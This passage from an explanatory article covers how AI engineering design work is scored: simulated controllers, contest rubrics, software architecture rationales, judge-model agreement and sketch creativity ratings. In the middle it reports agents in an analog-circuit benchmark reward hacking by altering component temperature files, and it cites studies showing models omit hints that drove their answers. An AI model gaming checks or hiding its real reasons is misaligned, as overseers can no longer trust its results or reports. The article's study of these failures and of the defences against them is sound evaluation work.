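where t is the time in seconds. The temperature is within 2% of the target once e^(−Kt) has fallen to 0.02, which takes about 4/K seconds. Meanwhile the heater's output, or control effort, follows

effort = 1 + (10K − 1) × e^(−Kt)

It starts at 10K and ends at 1, the level needed to hold the new temperature. A larger K gives a faster response but requires a larger initial input.

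Suppose the only requirement is to settle within 20 seconds. The table compares two values of K with a controller of a slightly different form, 3 + 0.27/s.

| Controller | Settling time | Initial effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle (K = 0.25) | 16 s | 2.5 | Pass |
| Fast (K = 1) | 4 s | 10 | Pass |
| 3 + 0.27/s | 17 s | 3 | Pass |

All three controllers pass, but 3 + 0.27/s is a poor choice because the gentle controller Pareto-dominates it, settling sooner and with less effort. A program can detect this without knowing anything about the user's priorities.

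The gentle controller needs less effort and the fast one needs less time, so neither dominates the other. To choose between them, someone has to decide how many seconds a unit of effort is worth. If that number is w, the gentle controller's total is 16 + 2.5w seconds and the fast one's is 4 + 10w. The fast controller has the lower total when w is below 1.6, and the gentle one does when w is above 1.6. A factory whose product spoils at the wrong temperature would probably choose the fast controller, while one with a fragile heater would probably choose the gentle one. The simulator measures time and effort correctly, but w depends on the factory, which the simulator has no information about.

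Adding a requirement can rule out one of the controllers, but the person who adds it chooses which one. An effort limit of 5 would eliminate the fast controller, and a time limit of 10 seconds would eliminate the gentle one. Quality scores involve a similar choice. In the design optimisation tasks of *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use professional engineering software, a design that fails the feasibility checks gets zero, and a quality score ranks the rest. The score distinguishes between designs that a pass mark would treat as equal, but whoever wrote it decided in advance what counts as better.

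This is also where most of the design rationale is. For example, "I chose K = 0.25 because the heater is fragile" is a good reason if that is true, but EngDesign's design field would contain only the coefficients.

### Designs that pass the simulation and fail in use

A simulation can also mispredict how a design will behave. The fast controller initially requires ten times the heat needed to hold the new temperature. If the real heater can supply only 2.5 times the holding heat, no controller can bring the temperature within 2% of the target in less than 5 seconds. A simulation that omits this limit would still give a time of 4 seconds.

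In engineering practice such gaps can be disastrous. In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger while engineers were lowering it in the water before fitting the deck. The designers had checked it with finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. Their model represented the junctions between the base's hollow cells poorly and underestimated the shear stresses there by about 47%, so some walls were too weak. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of about 65 metres.

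The designers of Sleipner A made an honest mistake, but an AI agent trying to raise its score may look for weaknesses in a simulation or create them. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* reports that a review of its tasks for possible shortcuts found reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the task intends. This included attempts to change the temperature coefficients in the files that describe how the manufacturer's components behave. False coefficients might make a circuit appear to work equally well hot and cold in the simulation, but they would not change how the manufactured chip behaves.

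The developers responded by having the agent submit only its circuit, which a separate verifier tests with protected component files. The verifier also rejects prohibited idealised parts. Agents can read all the requirements but not the test programs. This is a sensible defence against tampering, but it would not catch an unintentional error like the one at Sleipner, because the verifier can be no more accurate than its component models. The benchmark also tests only the circuit diagram, so some circuits that pass could still fail once they are laid out on a chip, where the wiring affects the signals.

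### Rubrics from modelling contests

Simulation helps little when a problem does not specify what to measure. Zhou and colleagues therefore used rubrics to score the 43 contest problems in EngiBench. They started with nearly 1,000 questions from student modelling contests between 2010 and 2024, and kept only those with official marking standards.

A language model turned each official standard into a draft rubric covering up to four abilities: picking out relevant information, balancing objectives, handling uncertainty and applying specialist knowledge. Each ability that a problem tests is worth 10 points. Two reviewers with engineering backgrounds independently checked every rubric, and first-prize winners from national or international modelling contests settled any disagreements. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act as judges, and human annotators correct the average of their marks.

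The paper also compares purely automatic scores with purely human ones. On the original wording of the problems, the automatic and human averages for the 16 models differ by a mean of 0.17 points out of 10 and by at most 0.33. The rank correlation, calculated from the same published averages, is 0.97. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the models tested, and there is no sign of self-preference, since both got slightly lower averages from the automatic scoring than from people.

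This is good evidence that the automatic scores can rank models. It is weaker evidence that they are right about any particular answer, because marks that are too high on one problem and too low on another cancel out in an average. It also does not show that the marks are valid, since a person and a machine that follow the same incomplete rubric will give the same unfair mark.

The published scoring examples suggest that this is a real risk. One problem asks how many weather units can exchange their data within eight minutes. One answer used the inequality N(N − 1)/2 ≤ 8 to get four units, and scored 0 out of 5 under the heading "Mixed-Integer Programming" because it had not set up an optimisation model. The answer deserved a low mark overall, since it ignored a requirement for 97% reliability. But the inequality can be solved without optimisation software, because four units need six exchanges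 and five need ten, so four is the most that fit.

In another problem, eight people control a drum by pulling on ropes, and the answer has to calculate how far the drum tilts. One answer lost all 4 points for numerical simulation, partly because it had no Monte Carlo analysis, in which a program repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. It didn't quantify uncertainty in any other way either. But an answer that worked out the effect of timing errors with algebra could lose the same 4 points, even though it would answer the question more exactly.

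The judge models must mark "strictly according to the criteria", and the annotators who correct the marks use the same criteria. Zhou and colleagues don't describe any way to credit a sound approach that the rubric leaves out. Such an approach, like the propeller explanation in the drone question, earns marks only where it overlaps with the rubric. Rewording the criteria would help. For example, the criterion "Shows how uncertain inputs affect the result" would allow both algebra and Monte Carlo analysis, though applying it would take more expertise.

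A rubric can also give too high a score to a well-described plan. The highest-scoring published example, with an average of 9.475, concerns a sheep farm that has to schedule its pens without knowing how many lambs will be born. An empty pen costs one unit a day and a missing pen costs three. The answer earned marks for a plan to simulate 1,000 random scenarios, but the scoring procedure does not run the simulation, so two schedules with very different costs could get the same mark if their descriptions were equally convincing. This problem gives the relative weights that were missing for the two controllers, so a program could run each proposed schedule through the same random births and calculate its average cost. The rubric would then need to cover only the explanation.

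## Reasons for software architecture decisions

The architecture of a software system is its main parts and how they communicate. Programmers often argue about architecture in public, on question-and-answer sites and on the discussion pages of open-source projects, so researchers can collect real decisions along with the reasons people gave for them. Comparing a model's design rationale with those reasons is an imperfect way to score it, mainly because experts write down only a few of the good reasons for a decision.

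### What a recorded rationale contains

Horst Rittel thought that many planning problems have no correct solution. In 1973 he and Melvin Webber called such problems wicked. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no complete list of possible solutions. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and no final test can settle whether one worked. Chess problems are tame by comparison. Rittel and Webber were writing about social policy, but much of their description also fits software, where requirements are often incomplete and the people affected want different things.

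If no test can settle which solution is right, people can at least record their arguments. Kunz and Rittel (1970) proposed a notation of issues, positions and arguments for this purpose in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*. An argument can support or oppose a position. *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) describes a version in which an argument can also support or oppose another argument, and working on one issue raises new ones.

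Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, give an example from OpenZiti, an open-source networking project. (They are a different team from the one behind EngiBench.) In Rittel's terms, the record looks like this:

- Issue: how can users reach OpenZiti's controller and router over the internet without exposing them to floods of malicious traffic?
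- Position: use hole-punching, in which a go-between server called a supernode helps two machines connect directly.
- Argument: the supernode is a separate service, so an attacker who takes it over does not gain control of the other parts.
- Argument: there are many supernodes, so it is hard to flood all of them at once.
- Argument: even if every supernode fails, machines that are already connected stay connected.
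- Argument: only one service has to be open to the internet, and the system can manage without it for hours or days.

This record is unusually full, but it contains no rejected alternatives or arguments against the proposal. Hole-punching is known to fail with some types of router, so some users would still need a relay server. The third argument also has an unstated weakness, because machines not yet connected could not find each other while the supernodes were down. Either point would be correct in a model's answer, but it would not match anything in the record.

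Some omissions come from the notation, which *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) criticises for leaving out dependencies between issues and any issues that nobody deliberated. An experienced programmer, for instance, may choose a database out of habit without ever treating the choice as an issue. Other omissions occur because developers often lack the time or motivation to write their reasons down. Unlike with the faulty drone designs, where the reference answer was wrong, the reference here may be entirely correct and still be a poor standard because it is incomplete.

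### Matching a model's reasons with an expert's

Zhou, Li and colleagues collected 100 architecture problems, 50 from the programming site Stack Overflow and 50 from issues and discussions on the code-hosting site GitHub. All date from May 2023 or later, after the training data of the tested models ended. Each problem came with a decision and at least one reason for it. The "experts" were the people who gave those reasons. On Stack Overflow, they were users whose answers had been accepted by the questioner or upvoted by others. On GitHub, they were participants in projects with more than 200 stars, the site's measure of popularity.

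The researchers gave five models the problem and the decision and asked for the rationale. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and each one answered under three prompting methods:

- Zero-shot: the model gets the request with no further guidance.
- Chain of thought: the model works through the decision's advantages and disadvantages, then weighs them.
- Agents: five copies of the model with different roles choose up to six aspects of the decision, search the web, analyse each aspect, review the analysis and write up the trade-offs.

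These models are now far behind the best available, so the study is a poor guide to what AI can do today. It is still useful evidence about scoring, because a better model's answers would be compared with the same incomplete reference answers.

The researchers split every rationale into separate arguments and compared them by hand with the expert's. They then calculated two measures:

precision = matching arguments / all of the model's arguments

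recall = matching arguments / all of the expert's arguments

Suppose an expert gives two reasons and a model gives five, with one in common. The model's precision is 1/5 = 0.2 and its recall is 1/2 = 0.5. The study added up the matches and reasons over all 100 problems before calculating precision and recall. With zero-shot prompting, the models on average found nearly two thirds of the experts' reasons (recall 0.627), but the experts had mentioned only about a quarter of the reasons the models gave (precision 0.278).

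The precision of 0.278 is low largely because the experts wrote so little. They gave an average of 1.98 arguments per decision, compared with 4.55 for the zero-shot models. At that length, even a model that found every expert argument could have scored at most 1.98 / 4.55 = 0.44. A model could raise its precision by leaving out sound reasons that the expert did not mention.

A benchmark that ranked the models by precision would have put Llama 3 8B above GPT-4, even though Llama 3 8B had the largest share of misleading arguments (5.01%) and GPT-4 the smallest (1.45%). In the zero-shot test, GPT-4 had the highest recall of the five models but the lowest precision, 0.250, because it gave the most arguments. Llama 3 8B had a precision of 0.286.

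### Giving credit for reasons the experts left out

Zhou, Li and colleagues saw this problem and graded every argument a second time, using four labels. An argument was "insightful" if it matched one of the expert's, "helpful" if it was correct and relevant but absent from the expert's answer, "uncertain" if they could not tell whether it was correct, and "misleading" if it was wrong. The zero-shot averages were:

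| Label | Share of the models' arguments |
|---|---|
| Insightful (matched the expert) | 27.4% |
| Helpful | 64.5% |
| Uncertain | 4.9% |
| Misleading | 3.2% |

If helpful arguments count as correct, precision for the same model answers rises from about 0.27 to 0.92. The lower figure measures how often the models gave the same reasons as one expert, and the higher one how often they gave reasons the researchers considered sound.

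The choice between these measures also changes which prompting method looks best:

| Method | Arguments per decision | Precision | Recall | Insightful or helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.55 | 0.278 | 0.627 | 91.9% |
| Chain of thought | 5.77 | 0.237 | 0.684 | 93.1% |
| Agents | 5.31 | 0.267 | 0.715 | 94.3% |

Zero-shot prompting has the highest precision but comes last on the other two measures. The differences in the final column are small, but they are consistent with the share of misleading arguments, which was 3.2% with zero-shot prompting and 1.6% with agents.

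The 0.92 figure is not a reliable measure of the true precision, though. The researchers were not members of the projects, so they could not always know whether a helpful argument mattered there. Arguments can also be labelled helpful too easily, because almost any architecture decision affects maintenance, testing and future growth, and a model can mention all three with little analysis of the problem. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 gave 14 arguments for one decision. Zhou, Li and colleagues found some of the chain-of-thought arguments superficial, such as a remark that a design would make the code more complex, with no explanation of where or why. Counting every helpful argument as correct would reward this kind of padding.

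The authors did all this grading by hand. One classified the roughly 7,800 arguments and three others reviewed the results. In a trial on 15 rationales, two authors agreed well on which arguments matched the expert's (kappa 0.86) and slightly less well on the four labels (kappa 0.74). People therefore seem able to judge fairly reliably whether two arguments give the same reason. A judge model might well be able to do this too, but it would automate only the comparison with the expert's list, which undervalued GPT-4.

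The researchers rejected automatic text-similarity scores, including BLEU and ROUGE, after a trial on ten rationales. The models' wording differed so much from the experts' that the scores were very low for all three prompting methods, which made it hard to draw valid conclusions from them. For example, "Isolating the go-between limits the damage from a break-in" gives the same reason as the first argument in the OpenZiti record but shares hardly any words with it. "Even if every supernode fails, machines that are already connected lose their connection" shares most of its words with the third argument but contradicts it.

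### Architecture questions with a correct answer

The evidence for automatic scoring is much better in the neighbouring field of computer architecture, which covers the design of processors, memory and the connections between them. *QUARCH* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,671 questions, of which 1,124 need a free-form answer. A judge model compares each of these answers with a stored solution.

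To test the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers drew 100 free-form questions at random and collected 925 answers from ten models. Eleven experts marked the answers, with up to three experts on each, and the majority decided. The judge agreed with the experts' verdict on 827 answers, or 89.4%. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, but the table of verdicts supports this one.) Kappa, calculated from the same table, is 0.79, so the agreement is well above chance. The first two experts to mark an answer agreed 90.9% of the time, and the other 84 answers needed a third opinion.

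These two percentages are not quite comparable, because one measures agreement with a majority and the other agreement between individuals. When the first two experts disagreed, the third sided with one of them, so on average each of the first two matched the final verdict (841 + 42) / 925 = 95.5% of the time. That figure is inflated because their own votes helped decide the verdict. The gap between judge and expert is probably somewhat larger than 1.5 points, but the judge still did well.

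It did well partly because the questions are much less open than they look. One design question describes a computer with 32 processor cores that share a cache, a small and fast memory. It asks whether a certain method of dividing the cache between programs would be desirable if each item could be stored in as many places as possible. The stored answer is no, because the method has to track which items were used least recently, which is impractical with so many places, and because the number of possible divisions becomes very large. This is a real trade-off, but the numbers in the question make it so one-sided that an expert can mark "yes" wrong without knowing who will use the computer.

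The benchmark also has only about 140 questions that test design or implementation, compared with nearly 1,000 that test analysis, such as working out how often a program reuses a piece of data. The 89.4% therefore comes mostly from questions whose answers follow from the facts given.

Marking is also simpler because Prakash and colleagues counted partly correct answers as incorrect. This is reasonable for a calculation, but a design rationale is often partly correct. When they let the judge use a separate "partially correct" label, it gave that label to 40% of GPT-4o's answers.

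Even at this level of agreement, the choice of judge affected the ranking. On the questions that go beyond recall, GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Flash by 73.2% to 71.9% when Claude was the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Gemini 3 Flash led by 79.8% to 79.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed 8 of its own 28 answers that the experts had marked wrong, whereas Claude passed 3 of 45. These samples are small, but the results are a good reason not to let a model mark its own answers.

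### Decisions that the code cannot settle

Software teams sometimes keep architecture decision records, short text files stored alongside the code. A typical record describes the context, the decision and its expected consequences, and has a status such as "accepted" or "rejected". The records can be used to check whether the team followed its decisions, which is a more limited task than judging the reasons for them.

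Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, tried to automate checking whether code follows architectural decisions, using 980 records from 109 GitHub projects. For each decision, a search program retrieved the five most similar pieces of code. A small model, Marco-o1, then judged whether the code complied, did not comply, or was insufficient to tell. The third label was meant for decisions about matters such as organisation, working processes or cost, which cannot be seen in code. Three other small models reviewed each verdict and gave their own.

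People checked a sample of 305 decisions and found that the four models were right on 83% to 91% of them. The models were best at recognising compliance and worst at recognising when the code did not provide enough evidence to judge. Marco-o1, Mistral Nemo and Qwen3 identified only 64% to 69% of those cases and gave a definite verdict on the rest. Llama 3.1 identified 92%, but 42% of the decisions it called unanswerable could be judged from the code.

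Bigger models would probably do better, and so would a search that retrieved more than five pieces of code. The instructions may also have caused some errors, because they required Marco-o1 to report a violation if it found no trace of a decision in the code. But a stronger model still couldn't learn from the code that a company chose a supplier because of an existing contract. Su and colleagues attributed 28% of the errors they analysed to missing or implied context.

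The high accuracy may also be slightly overstated. The three reviewing models received Marco-o1's verdict before producing their own, and the people who checked the sample saw the models' explanations, so neither group's judgments were independent.

### True, important and decisive

A reason given for a design decision may be false, true but unimportant in the case at hand, or unrelated to why the designer made the choice. The studies above mostly test whether the reason is false, which is the easiest of the three problems to detect.

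In one of the Stack Overflow problems, the decision was to run programs built for different versions of Microsoft's .NET in separate processes. GPT-3.5 defended this by claiming separate processes use the computer's resources more efficiently. But separate processes have to package and unpack all the data they exchange, which takes extra time. The decision may have been right, but this was a bad reason for it. A judge model with enough technical knowledge could catch the mistake, and a tester could confirm it by building both versions and timing them.

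Importance is harder to judge because it depends on the project. In one GitHub discussion, developers chose Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, as the basis for their software package. They mentioned Debian's general advantages, but also the time they would lose rewriting code if they had to migrate from other versions of Linux. According to Zhou, Li and colleagues, the models' rationales typically lacked such arguments, which come from experience with a project. A grader who didn't know the project could confirm that Debian is stable and widely used, but would have little idea whether that mattered more than the time spent rewriting code.

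One remedy would be to describe more of the project's circumstances in the question, such as the team's size, existing code and deadline. Another would be to ask several experts for their reasons and have them rank the combined list. Both would make the scoring fairer but would take a lot of expert time for each question. A ranked list, like a rubric, could still miss a good reason.

Zhou, Li and colleagues could not test whether a model's reasons drove a decision, because they told the models what the decision was and asked them only to justify it. The experts' reasons may not have driven the decisions either. On Stack Overflow, the person who explains a solution is usually not the one who decides to adopt it, and the questioner may have accepted the answer simply because the code worked.

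Models' stated reasons can leave out what determined their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but not the hint that prompted it.

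*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) found a similar problem without planting hints. Models were asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This was fairly common in GPT-4o mini and very rare in the best reasoning models of the time. These questions have factual answers, so a contradiction is easy to spot. But if a model defended two opposite designs on different occasions, it might be inconsistent, or the designs might be equally good.

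A more suitable way to test design rationale would be to change one requirement and check whether the decision and the reasons change with it. Suppose a model recommends building an online shop as a single program instead of many small services, and explains that a team of four could not maintain that many. The tester asks again with a team of 200. If the model now recommends separate services, team size probably influenced its choice. If it still recommends a single program but now cites low running costs, the original explanation is doubtful. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the shop's name, to see how much the recommendation varies anyway.

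Much of this test could run automatically. A script can change the requirement, repeat each version of the question many times and count the decisions, and a judge model can check whether the stated reasons mention team size. The results would still need careful interpretation, because a design can have several sufficient reasons. If the shop also had a tiny budget, a single program might remain the right choice for a team of 200, and the model's first explanation could still have been accurate. The tester would then also have to change the budget, both alone and together with the team size.

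Neither Zhou, Li and colleagues nor Su and colleagues ran a test like this. Among these studies, Prakash and colleagues came closest, with an observation about unstated assumptions. By convention, each address in a computer's memory refers to one byte, but models sometimes assumed it referred to a larger unit called a word. They could answer correctly once the question stated the convention. This shows that a stated requirement can change a model's answer, but the researchers did not examine whether the model's explanation changed to match.

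## Product sketches rated by experts and by vision-language models

Early in a project, a designer may have only a rough drawing and a few handwritten words. Such a sketch has no exact dimensions or materials, so a program can't simulate it. Engineering researchers have instead scored sketches by measuring how rare their features are or by asking experts for ratings, and have recently tried replacing the experts with vision-language models. A 2026 study concludes that these models approach expert level. For creativity that is partly true, but the expert level is low because the experts hardly agreed with each other.

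### Novelty by counting

The best-known counting method comes from Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith (2003), in *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*. The scorer divides each idea into attributes, such as what drives a vehicle and what it travels on, and counts how many ideas in the set share each solution:

S = 10 × (T − C) / T

T is the number of ideas in the set, and C is the number of those ideas that use the same solution, including the idea being scored. The idea's novelty is the weighted average of S over its attributes, and the scorer chooses the weights.

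Suppose ten students each sketch a milk frother. Seven use a whisk, two use steam, and one is a jar that the user shakes. Six run on batteries and four, including the jar, run on muscle power. If method and power source count equally, the jar gets 9 for its method and 6 for its power source, an average of 7.5. A battery-powered whisk gets 3 and 4, an average of 3.5. Then a second class adds eight hand-shaken jars and two battery-powered whisks.

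| | First class only | Both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-shaken jar | 7.5 | 4.75 |
| Battery-powered whisk | 3.5 | 5.75 |

The two sketches have not changed, but the whisk is now the more novel one. In an AI benchmark, a model's novelty score would also depend on which other models the tester included, and adding a new model could change the ranking of the others. The tester would also have to combine the scores of each model's many ideas into one score, and *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity* argues that there is no established way to do this.

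Shah and colleagues also describe a version in which judges fix the scores in advance, for example 3 for a common solution and 10 for an unexpected one. These scores don't depend on which other designs are in the set, but someone has to decide what counts as common. The researchers tried both versions on 46 air-powered devices from a student contest. The two versions' scores correlated at 0.94, but each correlated at only about 0.6 with the students' novelty ratings of each other's devices.

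The formula and the students disagreed about some devices. One device worked like a catapult and travelled 200 feet, while no other got past 26. The formula ranked it joint first for novelty, with a score of 8.46. The students' average rating for it was 5.43, the second lowest, although according to the paper's text they found it one of the two most unusual. The text or the table must be wrong. The students gave their highest average rating, 8.73, to a jet-powered boat. The formula gave the boat only 6.45 because jets were common, even though only two devices travelled on water.

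Counting is also less objective than the formula makes it seem, because people choose the attributes and weights. Fiorineschi and Rotini (2023), in *Uses of the novelty metrics proposed by Shah et al*, found 61 papers that had used the original method. Only 18 of them mentioned checking whether raters agreed, and none gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the scoring. They also point out that the counting version can't establish historical novelty, because it compares ideas only with others from the same session. The shaken jar, for example, could be unique in its class even if shops already sold it.

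### Judge models shown nine examples

*AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether judge models could reproduce experts' ratings of 934 milk frother sketches from earlier studies. Two experts and three trained novices had rated each sketch from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The experts had graduate degrees or graduate coursework in a field related to engineering design, and the novices had learned the scale from examples that experts selected.

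A second set contained 143 sketches of smartphone holders. Three experts had rated them for uniqueness and for technical goodness, meaning how well the design suited additive manufacturing (3D printing).

The researchers built five judges. Three used GPT-4o: one received only the sketch, one only a text description of it, and one both. The other two used OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 and received both. The prompts for all but the sketch-only judge included nine examples, each with a text description and an expert rating. The examples covered the whole scale, and the two experts had agreed on the rating for each. In small trials, neither more examples nor pictures of the examples improved the results.

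About 875 frother sketches remained for the test. Edwards and colleagues compared each judge and novice with each expert in nine ways:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with larger penalties for larger gaps |
| Intraclass correlation | Much the same, treating the ratings as continuous |
| Mean absolute error | The average size of the gap between two ratings |
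| Mean difference | Whether one rater is more generous overall |
| Limits of agreement | How widely the individual gaps spread |
| Equivalence test | Whether the mean difference is reliably under one point |
| Rank correlation | Whether the raters put the sketches in the same order |
| Wilcoxon test | Whether there is a detectable systematic difference |
| Top-set overlap | Whether the raters choose the same best sketches |

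For seven of these, a judge passes if its result is within 20% of the two experts' result. For example, if the experts' kappa is 0.24, the judge needs a kappa of at least 0.19. The equivalence and Wilcoxon tests have their own pass rules.

### The case for expert-equivalent judges

The true creativity of a milk frother isn't known, so a judge's ratings can't be checked against a correct score. Experts also agree with each other imperfectly, and more on some qualities than on others. Edwards and colleagues therefore use the experts' level of agreement on each quality as the baseline, and argue that a machine should be held to the same standard. On this view, a machine can replace a second expert if its ratings differ from the first expert's no more than the second expert's do.

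They allow the 20% margin because most judges agreed with an expert less closely than the experts agreed with each other. A strict cutoff would have failed nearly all the judges and hidden the differences between them. They also compare judges with each expert separately, since an average such as 3.5 is a rating neither expert gave.

By this standard, the best judges did well on three of the four frother qualities. The table shows the number of tests passed out of nine, averaged over three runs. The best judge varies by row.

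| Quality | Best judge, Expert 1 | Best novice, Expert 1 | Best judge, Expert 2 | Best novice, Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 7.67 | 9 | 8.67 | 9 |
| Drawing quality | 8 | 5 | 8.67 | 8 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Usefulness | 3.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2 |

On creativity, o3's ratings were closer to Expert 2's than Expert 1's were. In the run that the paper tabulates in full, o3's ratings had an average error of 1.08 points against Expert 2's and a rank correlation of 0.26 with them. Between the two experts, the figures were 1.26 points and 0.21. Nine examples in a prompt were apparently at least as effective as the training that the novices received.

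Vision-language models are also cheaper than experts. Edwards and colleagues assume that an expert charges $200 an hour and rates a sketch in 15 seconds, so rating 1,000 sketches would cost $833. If the expert rated only nine, that would cost $7.50 (the paper gives $12.50, apparently a slip), and o1 could rate the other 991 for about $168. The saving of nearly 80% is somewhat optimistic, because two experts would have to rate many more than nine sketches to find nine that they agree on and that cover the whole scale.

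The advantage of reasoning models may not carry over to other visual work. In *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026), reasoning models such as o1 and o3 did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the models listed as non-reasoning, at about 73%.

### Usefulness, and the choice of expert

The two experts agreed most on usefulness, but the AI judges and novices did worst on it. Edwards and colleagues suggest that experts assess usefulness with specialised rules of thumb that a few examples don't convey. This is plausible, since a frother that looks fine in a sketch may be impossible to clean.

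The pass mark also contributed, because it rises with the experts' agreement. If their kappa were 0.6, a judge would need 0.48 to pass and would fail badly with 0.24, which counts as a full match with the experts on creativity. So the low scores for usefulness don't prove that the judges were worse at judging it than creativity, and the higher scores for creativity are less impressive than they look.

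Zhang, Han and Ahmed-Kristensen (2025), in *Exploring the use of LLMs to evaluate design creativity*, also found that experts agreed more on usefulness than on novelty. Two designers with over ten years' experience rated 78 written ideas for holding hot drinks, and the reliability of their combined ratings was 0.92 for usefulness and 0.80 for novelty. Ten language models rated the same ideas, and most came closer to the experts when they first had to answer a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether any other product has the same function. But Zhang and colleagues counted a model's score as matching the experts' whenever both fell in the same one of four broad bands, and they did not correct for chance agreement.

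For the smartphone holders, the result depended heavily on which expert the judge had to match. On uniqueness, o3 passed an average of 8.33 tests against Expert 2 but only 3.33 against Expert 1, who used the scale differently from the other two.

The choice of baseline pair also affected which judges passed. Edwards and colleagues say they chose Experts 1 and 2 because that pair had the highest raw agreement across the two qualities. But in the uniqueness run they tabulate, that pair's kappa was 0.42, while Experts 2 and 3 had a kappa of 0.66. With Experts 2 and 3 as the baseline, the pass mark for kappa would have risen from 0.34 to 0.53. Against Expert 2, o3 would still have passed with 0.55, but the text-only judge would have failed with 0.50.

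### Passing without agreeing

The tabulated creativity run contains some stranger results. These are four of the comparisons, with the two experts first:

| Comparison | Kappa | Average error | Equivalence test | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 0.24 | 1.26 | – | – |
| o3 and Expert 2 | 0.24 | 1.08 | Pass | 7 |
| o3 and Expert 1 | 0.15 | 1.29 | Pass | 4 |
| Trained Novice 1 and Expert 1 | −0.01 | 1.62 | Pass | 3 |
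| Trained Novice 3 and Expert 1 | −0.06 | 1.50 | Pass | 4 |

Both novices agreed with Expert 1 slightly less than expected by chance, and both passed the equivalence test. Trained Novice 3 passed the same four tests as o3.

An ordinary significance test looks for evidence that two raters differ, but finding none doesn't show that they are the same, because the sample may be too small. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the raters' mean difference is at least as large as a set margin, here one point in either direction. They pass only if the data show that the difference is smaller. In practice this takes two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. Edwards and colleagues chose one point because their experts typically differed by about that much on a single sketch.

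Trained Novice 1 rated the sketches 0.88 points higher than Expert 1 on average. The differences had a standard deviation of about 1.8 across 875 sketches, so the standard error of the mean was about 1.8 / √875 = 0.06. The mean is therefore nearly two standard errors below the limit of 1, which is enough to pass the test. But the test does not measure agreement on individual sketches, and large differences in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the mean. For about 95% of the sketches, the novice's rating was between 4.5 points higher and 2.7 points lower than the expert's, on a scale with only five points between its ends.

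A rater can do well on mean difference and average error by staying near the average rating. Suppose an expert rates ten sketches 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, which average 3, and another rater gives every sketch a 3 without looking. The mean difference is zero and the average error is 8 / 10 = 0.8 points, well below the 1.26 between the real experts. But kappa is zero, because the second rater's scores don't distinguish good sketches from bad ones.

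With several hundred sketches in the same proportions and the pass marks from the creativity run, the lazy rater would pass six of the nine tests, failing only weighted kappa, intraclass correlation and rank correlation. It would pass top-set overlap because its scores tie all the sketches for first place, so the scoring rule puts them all in the top set. The overlap score would be about 0.5, above the pass mark of 0.46. No judge model or novice passed more than five tests against Expert 1 in the creativity run.

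This is the best case for a rater that always gives the same score, because that score has to match the expert's average. None of the judges in the study did this, but some do drift towards the middle of the scale. *TO-Agents* (2026) used an AI judge to rate structural designs from 1 to 5. In one set, the most common disagreement was the judge giving a 3 where a person had given a 2, which happened in 31 of 200 pairs of ratings.

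Edwards and colleagues use nine tests because a single test can mislead. They note that on drawing quality, Trained Novice 3 often passed the equivalence test with a low average error while failing both agreement measures and the rank correlation. But counting the tests passed weights them equally, which undoes part of this precaution. For creativity, the three tests that the lazy rater fails are the most informative. In the tabulated run, o3 passed all three against Expert 2 and failed all three against Expert 1, though it missed the rank correlation only narrowly.

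### How many experts a creativity score needs

These results suggest that o3 rated creativity about as well as one of the experts, though it is less clear how meaningful that is. Edwards and colleagues cite 0.7 as the usual minimum reliability for a panel's average rating in the Consensual Assessment Technique.

Amabile's formula for that reliability, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, also shows how many experts it would take to reach 0.7. It needs r, the reliability of one expert. The intraclass correlation between the two experts, which estimates r, was 0.24 for creativity, the same as kappa. With R as the target of 0.7, solving for n, the number of experts, gives:

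n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R)) = (0.7 × 0.76) / (0.24 × 0.3) = 7.4

So the researchers would need eight experts:

| Experts | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.72 |

The calculation assumes that other experts would agree about as well as these two, and one pair is weak evidence for that. For the smartphone holders, the intraclass correlation on uniqueness was 0.43, so four experts would be enough. Agreement was higher in the hot drinks study, where the 0.80 for novelty implies a reliability of 0.8 / (2 − 0.8) = 0.67 for a single designer. Those designers rated written ideas against a definition of novelty, which is probably easier than rating the creativity of a sketch.

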